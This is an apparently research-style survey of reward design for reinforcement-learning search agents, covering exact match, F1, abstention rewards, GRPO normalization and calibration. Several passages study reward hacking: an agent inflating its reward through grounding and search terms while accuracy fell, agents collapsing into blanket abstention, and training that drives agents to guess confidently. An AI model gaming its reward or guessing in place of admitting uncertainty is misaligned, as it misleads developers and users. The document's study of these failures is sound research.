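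The full Search-R1++ recipe combines the F1+ reward with the shorter prompt and REINFORCE, an older and simpler training method than PPO. It scored 0.442, compared with 0.403 for the paper's reproduction of Search-R1, but only part of that gain comes from the reward.

### Exact match with a very small agent

Jayadas and colleagues found the opposite ranking with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model about a ninth the size of the larger one in Search-R1++. They trained it on MuSiQue with GRPO and compared three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum reward for a correctly formatted attempt. They ran each reward with three random seeds. Within the first 180 training steps, the longest period that all nine runs completed, training with exact match gave the lowest score with every seed. Its average exact-match score on seven question sets was 0.271, compared with 0.305 for F1 and 0.307 for F1 with the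 minimum reward.

If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last with all three seeds one time in 27, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. One exact-match run that continued to step 310 recovered from 0.249 to 0.318, so the reward may just be slow to take effect. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they report scores on, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally.

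Their proposed explanation is that a small model almost never earns an exact-match reward. Early in training, about 4.5% of attempts matched exactly. With five attempts per question, all five would fail about 79% of the time if every question were equally hard, and more often if difficulty varies. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores zero. F1 can still give a wrong answer that shares a word with the reference a higher score than one that doesn't. The team didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, so this remains a hypothesis. They also note that larger groups might solve the problem without partial credit.

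Their test scores also provide rare direct evidence on wording. An answer that passes cover match but fails exact match contains the reference plus extra text. The exact-match score divided by the cover-match score is therefore the share of answers containing the reference that had no extra text.

| Training reward | Exact match | Cover match | Share with no extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.092 | 0.146 | 63% |
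| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.300 | 90% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.370 | 82% |
| F1 with minimum payment | 0.307 | 0.353 | 87% |

The model learned to trim its answers under all three rewards, and most under exact match, as the formulas predict. A rise in exact match therefore reflects both better searching and more concise answers. If the model trained on exact match had kept adding as much text as it did before training, its cover-match score of 0.300 would have corresponded to an exact-match score of only about 0.19. Prompts can have a similar effect. Before any training, replacing a long default prompt with a minimal one multiplied the model's exact-match score by 6.6.

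The larger difference was again in whether the agent answered. On the four multi-hop question sets, 22.8% of attempts by the exact-match agents never reached an answer, compared with 12.7% for the F1 agents and 5.0% for the agents trained on F1 with the minimum reward. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match agents were the most accurate, at 38.6%. This suggests that their low scores came mainly from unfinished attempts, though it doesn't prove that they were better at answering, because they may have finished easier questions.

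Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the limit on an attempt's length is responsible. An attempt that reaches the limit has no answer and earns zero. A wrong answer often earns slightly more than zero under F1, so the agent learns to finish, but it still earns zero under exact match. By the end of training, about 1% of attempts with either F1 reward hit the limit, compared with 9.7% to 35.6% with exact match, depending on the seed.

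### When the reward and correctness diverge

In this experiment, an attempt that followed the required format but had an F1 of zero received a reward of 0.1. The reward for a positive F1 was the F1 itself. A 30-word answer that shares one word with a two-word reference has an F1 of about 0.06, so it receives a smaller reward than a correctly formatted answer that shares no words with the reference.

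More importantly, the bonus makes the training reward a poor guide to accuracy. At the start of training, all three groups of agents had exact-match rates between 4.5% and 4.8%, but their average rewards were 0.045 for exact match, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the bonus. In the longest set of runs, the agent with the bonus reached the highest peak reward, 0.358, because it earned extra reward for well-formed wrong answers. Its peak exact-match rate in training was the lowest, at 20.5%. The agent trained on F1 alone peaked at a reward of 0.314 and an exact-match rate of 21.9%.

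However, rewarding wrong answers didn't make this agent worse on the test questions. With this reward, it finished more attempts, and its average score was as good as with F1. The main danger is that a developer may mistake a higher reward curve for a more accurate agent.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a case in which accuracy did fall. A search agent with 4 billion parameters held a training reward of about 0.50 while its exact-match score on separate test questions dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma at one point calls this an F1 reward, but the detailed account of the run shows that F1 was only one of five parts:

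reward = F1 + grounding − search cost − repeated queries − invalid actions

Each part after F1 also had its own weight. Grounding measured how many of the answer's words appeared in the retrieved text, so an agent that copied the wrong ship's name from a page about Tarnvik could earn full grounding credit. It could also avoid most of the penalties by searching once and formatting the query properly. By step 1,000 the agent made about one query per question and had a grounding score of about 88%, but its answers were correct less often. Training broke down at step 1,302 with very long outputs. Verma doubled the length limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

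Changing the weights would have left the agent free to collect the other four parts without a correct answer. Verma instead made those parts depend on F1:

reward = F1 + *g*(F1) × (grounding − search cost − repeated queries − invalid actions)

Here *g*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer now gets no credit for grounding. Verma reports that this stopped the agent from raising its reward at the expense of accuracy.

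The fix also switches off the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so twenty wasted searches are penalized no more than one. It inherits F1's mistakes as well. "Lake Constance" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Lake Geneva", which opens the gate to 0.31. Verma also warns that the gate is useless on questions so hard that F1 is nearly always zero, because the other parts then never count.

Training on F1 alone didn't work either. The agent made too many searches and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. The version with five independent parts lasted longer. The agent could exploit the extra parts, but they also limited behavior that F1 alone did not.

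### Why the studies disagree about F1

Training on F1 gave better results than training on exact match in R1-Searcher and with the 0.8-billion-parameter agent, but worse results in Search-R1++. Jayadas and colleagues attribute the difference to answer avoidance. They say F1 does worse when the agent stops answering and better otherwise. Model size doesn't predict whether the agent will stop answering, since R1-Searcher and Search-R1++ got opposite results with 7-billion-parameter models. The 0.8-billion-parameter agent was trained on F1 without a reward for correct formatting and didn't collapse, so that reward isn't necessary to prevent answer avoidance. The cause of answer avoidance is still unknown.

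The training method may explain part of the difference. The small agent used GRPO, which learns from score differences within a group of answers, and F1 should leave fewer groups with identical scores. The Search-R1++ comparison used PPO, which doesn't depend on those differences. Model size would then matter because it determines how often groups have identical scores, and partial credit helps less when a model often answers correctly. When Xu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on exact match with both methods, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO (0.433 against 0.422), although its training was less stable. None of these studies varied the reward and the training method together, so this explanation is a conjecture.

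The two controlled comparisons rank F1 and exact match differently, but in both, F1 produced slightly wordier answers, and the agent trained with the lower-scoring reward failed to answer more often. Both comparisons also included almost the same remedy. F1+ subtracts 0.1 from an attempt with no answer, while the minimum reward gives 0.1 to a well-formed wrong answer, so under both a wrong answer with no matching words earns 0.1 more than no answer. This improved scores substantially where F1 had collapsed and made little difference to average scores where it hadn't.

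For a developer, choosing between exact match and F1 therefore seems less important than checking how often the agent finishes and comparing rewards by a common score on questions outside the training set. Replacing either rule with a strict model judge would remove most of the pressure to word answers a particular way. But it wouldn't encourage the agent to finish, because a blank and a wrong answer would still both earn zero.

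## Guessing, missing answers and "I don't know"

Suppose an agent has identified Anders Quill but can't find out which of his ships was the largest. It can guess a name, say that it doesn't know, or keep searching until it hits a limit and never answer. An abstention is an explicit statement that the agent doesn't know or lacks the evidence. A missing answer is not an abstention, because the agent may have run out of steps. Exact match gives zero to an abstention, a missing answer and a wrong guess, so only a guess has any chance of earning more. Training with this reward makes agents abstain less. But some agents trained this way have become more likely to give no answer at all, which the incentive to guess doesn't explain.

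### When a guess pays

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ, while an abstention still earns 0. The average reward for answering is

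*p* − (1 − *p*)λ = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

which is above zero only if

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

If the agent has narrowed Quill's largest ship down to five equally likely names, *p* is 0.2.

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Answering pays if *p* is above | Average reward for guessing at *p* = 0.2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Guess |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.60 | Abstain |

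A reward for abstaining works the same way as a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *r*, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if *p* is above *r*. A reward of 0.5 therefore sets the same threshold as λ = 1.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading, which gives no credit for "I don't know", encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. They show, with a proof they call trivial, that abstaining never gives a model the best expected score under such grading, however unsure it is. More importantly, they found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

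This can rank the less reliable model first. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

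Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that some questions are unanswerable however well a model searches. Every BrowseComp question has a stored answer, so an agent that abstains has always failed to find it, but a user would still want to know that it had failed.

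Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer loses no points and hold back when it does. For example, the question could include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. The penalty for a confidence threshold *t* is *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%.

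Most later papers extend this argument or add other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies it to reward models trained on human preferences, since people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it alongside human raters' preference for pleasing answers and a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's summary denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a model that says "I don't know" states no falsehood but still fails the proof's standard of matching the truth.

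Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "probably the *Grey Petrel*".

### What training does to abstention

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the search agent that the ReSearch project trained from it. Both received 80 multi-hop questions and an instruction to write "I don't know" if they couldn't solve one. With training, accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rose from 41.25% to 51.25%. Precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%.

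| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

The abstention rate fell from 18.75% to a reported 3.65%. No whole number of abstentions out of 80 questions gives 3.65%, but three abstentions, or 3.75%, would fit the reported precision.

The trained model abstained 12 fewer times, giving eight more right answers and four more wrong ones. Many users would accept that trade. The untrained model is preferable only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good.

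Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, tested this more directly by removing the evidence. For each question, they searched a copy of Wikipedia for passages that gave the answer, hid them, and repeated the search until none turned up, for up to four rounds. The right response was then to abstain, which the prompt allowed. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with Search-R1's exact-match recipe. Within 100 steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed.

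In the main comparison, exact-match training reduced abstention most in the models that had abstained most to begin with. The rate fell from 49.2% to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 36.3% to 5.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one, and from 5.0% to 2.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

However, before training reduced its abstentions, the Qwen model abstained on many questions that it could have researched. Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

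Losing these abstentions still led to many more errors. On seven ordinary question sets, exact-match training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 28.8% to 36.5% but lowered its precision from 41.1% to 37.2%. These averages imply that wrong answers rose from roughly 41% of all questions to roughly 62%. Per hundred questions, the agent gave about eight more right answers and about 20 more wrong ones, a much worse ratio than in Liu and colleagues' small test.

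The prompt used in training seems to matter too. Search-R1's training prompt didn't offer the option to abstain. With that prompt, the agent abstained on 0.2% of the questions with hidden evidence, but with a prompt that allowed abstention it did so on 36.6%. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained with that second prompt abstained on 1.4%. A plausible reason is that an agent that never abstains during training never learns that abstaining earns no reward. ReSearch doesn't fit this pattern well, since its agent almost stopped abstaining although its ordinary prompt apparently didn't offer the option either.

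### Why some agents stop answering

In the Search-R1++ experiments, agents trained with F1, and in one case with exact match, drifted towards giving no answer. Neither reward encourages caution, because a blank earns zero and a wrong answer never earns less. Under GRPO with exact match, blanks and wrong answers in the same group always get the same advantage. Under PPO, which Search-R1++ used to compare rewards, a blank can appear better than expected only if the predicted reward is inaccurate.

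The results also don't look like learned caution. A cautious agent would skip the questions it was likely to get wrong, which would raise its accuracy on the rest. In Search-R1++, accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly steady as the agent answered fewer of them, which suggests it was dropping easy and hard questions alike. It was also giving up reward it had already learned to earn. Both facts point to a failure of optimization.

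Reading the attempts that have no answer would be a better test. Yang and colleagues did this for a different agent, AWA-RL, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, had trained specifically to abstain. On 507 questions with hidden evidence, they recorded:

- no explicit abstentions
- wrong guesses in 26.8% of attempts
- text cut off by a length limit in 13.6%
- a request for a fifth search, when the limit was four, in 59.6%

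Most of this agent's missing answers came from attempts that ended because it tried to keep searching. Counting every missing answer as an abstention would therefore have overstated its abstention rate, at 73%.

The audit has two weaknesses. First, its limit of four searches cut the agent off unusually early, since Zhang and colleagues had allowed up to 20 turns. Raising the limit to eight searches left the recorded abstention rate at 0.6% or less. Second, Zhang and colleagues had taught the agent to write "not enough information", but that phrase is not among the examples Yang and colleagues give of refusals their software detects. If the software missed it, some of the "wrong guesses" were abstentions.

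None of this shows what the responses without an answer in Search-R1++ contained. But the very small agents trained on exact match also often hit a length limit before answering, so unfinished attempts are a more likely explanation than agents having learned to withhold answers.

### Fixed rewards for abstaining

The obvious fix is to give "I don't know" a small reward. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, starting reinforcement learning either from the ordinary model or from a version first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table shows averages over three multi-hop question sets.

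| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy, from scratch | Abstained, from scratch | Accuracy, after imitation | Abstained, after imitation | Precision, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.493 | 1.7% | 0.552 | 1.2% | 0.559 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| 0.10 | 0.000 | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| 0.20 | 0.000 | 92.1% | 0.488 | 23.9% | 0.649 |
| 0.40 | – | – | 0.469 | 33.8% | 0.708 |
| 0.60 | – | – | 0.438 | 42.1% | 0.750 |
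| 0.80 | – | – | 0.426 | 44.1% | 0.747 |

The agent trained from scratch abstained on almost every question, even though a reward of 0.05 for abstaining should make it do so only when its chance of being right is below 5%. It earned about 0.05 per question, while the same model trained without the reward was right almost half the time. Abstaining takes one step and always earns the reward, whereas a successful search takes several steps that an untrained model often gets wrong. Once the agent abstains on nearly every attempt, training has no successful searches left to reinforce.

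After imitation training, the agent could already search, and the same kind of reward worked much better. Precision rose with the reward up to 0.60, although accuracy fell throughout.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data also had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while the one that had first imitated searches abstained on 1.8%. When examples of abstention were added to the imitation data, the second agent abstained on between 10.7% and 13.1% of questions, but the rate did not rise steadily with the number of examples.

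Results outside search are more encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. Its 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By the threshold formula, an agent with this reward should answer only when it is certain. The formula describes the best policy for a reward, but training can produce an agent that answers more or less often than that policy would.

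### Why GRPO can cancel the penalty

GRPO causes part of the problem with small rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ whenever a group contains abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones. For example, if eight attempts at the moss question produce two abstentions that earn 0 and six wrong answers that earn −λ, the normalized advantages are the same for any positive λ.

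| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.075 | −0.75 |
| Abstention minus average | +0.075 | +0.75 |
| Wrong answer minus average | −0.025 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.043 | 0.433 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Multiplying the penalty by ten also multiplies the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages don't change. Two right answers and six wrong ones would receive the same advantages. If the agent never gets a question right, training therefore reinforces "I don't know" as strongly as it would reinforce finding the *Grey Petrel*, no matter how small the penalty is.

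λ affects the advantages again when the group has at least one right answer. With one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, an abstention's advantage is about −0.18 if λ is 0.1 and +0.71 if λ is 1. The size of the penalty therefore matters on questions that the agent sometimes solves, but not on those it always fails, which are most common early in training.

Yang and colleagues saw the predicted effect. With λ at 0.1 and the usual division, abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 steps, although the reward's threshold was only 9%. The same mathematics should apply to Zhang and colleagues' bonus of 0.05, since they also normalize rewards within each group. The effect probably contributed to the collapse they saw, but they didn't test this. They had removed training questions that the model always got wrong in a trial run, which should have made groups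 without a right answer less common.

The remedy is to subtract the group's average and skip the division. In single runs at λ = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the agent then abstained on 31.3%, 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9% of questions with hidden evidence. The rate was already substantial at λ = 0 because training included such questions and gave a correct abstention the full reward of 1. When the evidence was available, accuracy fell from 24.7% to as low as 20.9% at the higher penalties.

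The complete EchoSpec method uses λ = 0.1, includes a period of imitation, and gives a smaller reward when the agent answers correctly without finding the supporting passage. The table compares it with exact-match training. The first two columns are averages over seven ordinary question sets.

| Agent | Accuracy | Precision | Abstained, evidence hidden | Abstained, evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
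| Qwen 7B, exact match | 36.5% | 37.2% | 1.4% | – |
| Qwen 7B, EchoSpec | 34.9% | 47.1% | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama 8B, exact match | 41.7% | 42.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Llama 8B, EchoSpec | 36.7% | 55.4% | 52.5% | 25.0% |

The penalty accounts for part of this. One Qwen run had a precision of 48.4% with the penalty, and the matching run without it had 42.3%. But even with the penalty, EchoSpec's Qwen agent guessed on most questions whose evidence was missing. Its abstention rate was only about 10 points higher on those questions than when the evidence was available, compared with 27.5 points higher for Llama. Not all abstentions in the last column were mistakes, because an agent can fail to find a passage that is there.

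### Rewards that depend on the question

Liu and colleagues tried to make the reward depend on whether a question was too hard. Their method, BAPO, gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of the eight attempts in a group is right. In a preliminary run with this condition alone, the agent still abstained too readily, and its accuracy improved less than with the ordinary reward.

A weakness in the condition may explain this. If the agent solves a question one time in five, eight real attempts all fail about 17% of the time. If the agent abstains on six of the eight, the two remaining attempts both fail 64% of the time. So as the agent abstains more, more groups contain no right answer, and abstaining is rewarded more often.

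BAPO therefore adds two more controls. Early in training, it withholds the reward unless abstentions fall below 5%, and it turns the reward on fully once the validation score stops improving. It also withholds the reward when a group has at least four different answers, on the theory that the agent is still exploring. The table shows what happened to a 3-billion-parameter model when Liu and colleagues removed these parts.

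| Reward | Accuracy | Precision | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 45.1% | 45.1% | about 0% |
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| BAPO without the two added controls | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Fixed 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, BAPO raised average precision from 51.7% to 57.8% and lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 50.5%. To see whether its abstentions were justified, Liu and colleagues checked how the agent trained only on right answers did on the questions BAPO declined, using the best of five attempts. That agent failed on 76.7% of them, so nearly a quarter of BAPO's abstentions were on questions that a similar agent could solve. EchoSpec's abstentions were about as well justified, since Search-R1 was wrong on 77.9% of the questions that EchoSpec's Qwen agent declined.

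BAPO's published formula scores answers by character-level F1 and rewards abstention only if every answer in the group scores zero or less. Almost any two names share a letter, so nearly every wrong answer would score above zero and block the reward. The code presumably uses a stricter test for correct answers.

AWA-RL sets a separate reward for each question in advance. Zhang and colleagues first measure how often an agent trained without abstention solves the question. They call this share *p*, with a minimum of 0.05, and set the starting reward for abstaining to

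1 − *p*^γ

where γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. At their preferred value of 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.45 on a question that the earlier agent never solved, 0.28 on one that it solved a fifth of the time, and 0.13 on one that it solved half the time. If the agent's chances haven't changed, answering pays when *p* is above about 0.25. With γ = 1, the threshold would be 0.5.

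A second adjustment helps prevent collapse. The software compares the share of attempts in which the agent abstains with the share it expects from the measured success rates. If the agent abstains too often, the software lowers the reward, which can fall to −1 when the agent abstains on every attempt. If the agent abstains too rarely, the software raises the reward. It averages this adjustment over several steps so that chance variation doesn't keep changing the reward.

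After imitation, AWA-RL raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 and lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.529, while abstention rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. That is about 16 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones per hundred questions. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave similar precision, 0.649, but an accuracy of only 0.488. Training from scratch no longer collapsed, but with γ = 1 its precision was 0.475, below the 0.500 of an agent with no abstention reward, so the method still depends on a well-chosen γ.

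When Yang and colleagues tested AWA-RL themselves, they recorded explicit abstentions on only 0.2% to 1.1% of ordinary questions. Differences in search limits, refusal detection or model version could each have contributed to the discrepancy between the two papers, but neither paper shows which did.

### Scoring an agent that abstains

Abstentions count as errors in accuracy but are excluded from precision, so a system can easily inflate its precision by abstaining. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a system called MADAM-RAG, in which several agents debate the retrieved documents, reached a precision of 55.7% by abstaining on 66% of the questions, but its accuracy was 18.9%.

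Two metrics combine accuracy *A* and precision *P*. Liu and colleagues use a reliability score, where ρ is the share of questions on which the agent abstains, and Zhang and colleagues use RA-F1, the harmonic mean:

- Reliability = (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*A*
- RA-F1 = 2*PA* / (*P* + *A*)

Since (1 − ρ)*P* is just the accuracy, reliability simplifies to *A*(1 + ρ). It multiplies accuracy by a bonus for abstaining.

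Two hypothetical agents each receive 100 questions. Agent A gets 55 right and 45 wrong. Agent B gets 53 right, gets 27 wrong and abstains on 20. Agent B's results are close to those of AWA-RL.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| Precision | 0.550 | 0.663 |
| Reliability | 0.550 | 0.636 |
| RA-F1 | 0.550 | 0.589 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 0.25 | 43.75 | 46.25 |
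| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | 10 | 26 |

A ranks first only on accuracy. B gives two fewer right answers than A but 18 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better agent for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Reliability and RA-F1 don't account for how much harm a wrong answer does, but each implies a threshold for answering. Abstaining on one more question raises reliability if the chance of being right is below *A*/(1 + ρ), which is 0.55 for Agent A. For RA-F1, the threshold is half the agent's current RA-F1 score, or 0.275 for Agent A. Both thresholds rise with the agent's skill. An agent that answers everything with 90% accuracy could improve its reliability score by abstaining on a question it had an 80% chance of getting right, which few users would want.

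The choice of measure also affects what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining as leading to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the reward without doing the intended task. The agent trained with it had a reliability score of 44.8, the lowest of their variants. But under this reward, an agent does better to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, which is appropriate if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. Scored that way, the agent's average results give it about 14 points per hundred questions, compared with 6 for full BAPO and −10 for the agent trained only on right answers. Its behavior was roughly what the reward was meant to encourage, unlike that of the agent that abstained on 99.9% of questions for a reward of 0.05.

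Neither combined metric separates caution from skill. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AutoRefine, a search agent that never abstains, had an RA-F1 of 44.7, higher than EchoSpec with either Qwen (40.1) or Llama (44.2). Reporting the numbers of right, wrong and abstaining responses avoids this problem because readers can then decide how heavily to penalize errors.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

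An answering threshold helps only if the agent can estimate its chance of being right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, an agent that claims 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

BrowseComp's accuracy score ignores the confidence that agents must state, so an agent can claim 100% every time without losing a mark.

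Language models have some knowledge of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Calibration is harder on open questions. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and told them how much credit an abstention would earn. All four abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

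A simple check had the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question offered half credit for abstaining, the same check raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 on the equivalent scale, where an abstention earns nothing and an error loses 1 point.

These were general models answering factual questions, and they may be better or worse calibrated after a long search. The search-agent studies above recorded whether agents answered, but not how confident they said they were. Zhang and colleagues' fixed rewards still allow a rough check. With a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, an agent should answer only when it thinks its chance of being right is above 80%, so a well-calibrated agent should be right on more than 80% of the questions it attempts. Their agent was right on 74.7%. That suggests some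 overconfidence, although GRPO's division may also have kept training from enforcing the threshold. With a reward of 0.6, the agent was right on 75.0%, well above the 60% threshold, which is consistent with good calibration but doesn't establish it.

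## How rewarding only the answer changes the search

Developers who reward only correct answers assume that the agent will also learn to search well. Search-R1 did learn to search with this kind of reward, but agents trained this way also repeat queries, stop at the first page that states an answer, or keep searching when they already have what they need. It is harder to tell how much of this the reward causes, because models without this training do some of the same things.

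### One score for many queries

*ABSeeker* (2026) points out that because all the steps in an attempt share one score, useful steps in a failed attempt get no credit and flawed steps in a successful one get full credit. Averaging over many attempts reduces these errors but takes a lot of data.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested how much information is lost when only the answer is scored. They wrote 14,000 training questions with labelled supporting passages and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with answer F1 as the reward. In another run, they also rewarded each query that retrieved new supporting passages. Average F1 on seven question sets rose from 51.25% to 54.34%. The agent's queries also improved. On separate questions with labelled evidence, it retrieved 32.0% of the evidence it needed instead of 27.5%, with almost the same number of searches (2.55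 against 2.45).

Shuffling the credit among different attempts at the same question, so that it often went to the wrong query, reduced F1 to 52.22%. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on crediting the query that had found the evidence, which is impossible with a single score for the whole attempt.

### Training the search before the answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, looked for specific faults in agents trained only on exact match. They counted three deficient behaviors:

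- no search, where the agent answers from memory
- duplicate queries, where it sends the same query more than once in an attempt
- invalid searches, where at least one query is malformed or meaningless, such as a blank

At least one of these problems occurred in 23.36% of the 3-billion-parameter agent's attempts. The published figures for the 7-billion-parameter agent imply a rate of about 11%. For the smaller agent, the retrieved text contained the answer in 43.23% of the attempts with at least one of these problems and 64.48% of the others.

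That gap overstates the harm the three faults do. An agent that doesn't search retrieves nothing, so it fails this test by definition, and a hard question can cause both repeated queries and failure. In two thirds of the smaller agent's retrieval failures, and four fifths of the larger one's, none of the three faults occurred. The agent sent valid, varied queries and still didn't find the answer.

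Wang and colleagues' remedy, DeSA, splits training into two stages. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the text it retrieves contains the reference answer, regardless of its final answer. In the second, it earns the ordinary exact-match reward. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Attempts with a deficient behavior | Retrieved text contains the answer | Exact match |
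|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.36% | 59.50% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after stage 1 | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after stage 2 | 6.96% | 64.50% | 40.3% |

Average exact match across the seven question sets, weighted equally, rose from 33.6% to 36.3% on this model and from 39.6% to 41.8% on the larger one.

The last row shows that Stage 2 halved the rate of deficient behavior with exact match as its only reward. This is hard to reconcile with the view that answer-only rewards damage searching. Such a reward seems able to refine search habits that already work, even if it is poor at building them.

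Penalizing the faults directly worked less well. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 for deficient behavior in stage 1, the rate of that behavior fell to 5.09% by the end of the stage, but final accuracy was 34.7%, below DeSA's 36.3%. Combining the retrieval and answer rewards in a single stage gave 35.0%. Stage 1 also has to be short, because it doesn't reward correct answers. After about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while retrieval kept improving.

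### A controlled comparison

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the main opposing evidence. It compares Search-R1's exact-match reward with three methods that assign credit to individual steps, using the same code and training questions. The exact-match reward had the highest average score in three of the five combinations of model and query format.

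They also checked whether training had improved the queries. At each step of a trained agent's search, they gave the untrained model the same history, asked it for the next query, and compared the results. Exact-match training made the queries less accurate, lowering the share of supporting documents found from 41.73% to 37.23%. It also made them more varied, lowering the share of documents that the agent had already seen from 7.87% to 4.20%.

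The step-level methods also had side effects. GiGPO, which compares steps taken in similar situations across attempts, raised the share of supporting documents by nearly ten points but made the agent search less. IGPO rewards a search for raising the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Its agent searched three times per question, and 40% of the documents it retrieved were repeats. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) warns that dividing the evidence gained by the number of searches rewards an agent for stopping after one lucky retrieval.

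The document collection mattered more than any of these rewards. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. On 866 of those, Search-R1 got some attempts right and others wrong, so training reinforced answers the agent had probably guessed or remembered. Adding the missing documents raised scores by two to six points.

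### Eight copies of a false claim

An agent can retrieve a page that states an answer without finding out whether the answer is true. The EchoSpec study by Yang and colleagues separated the two, using 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with an identified Wikipedia passage that gives the answer. For each question, a language model wrote a short, unsupported claim naming a plausible wrong answer, and paraphrased it. The researchers added one, three or eight of these copies to a collection of 21 million passages. They left the passage with the correct answer in place, so the agent could still retrieve it.

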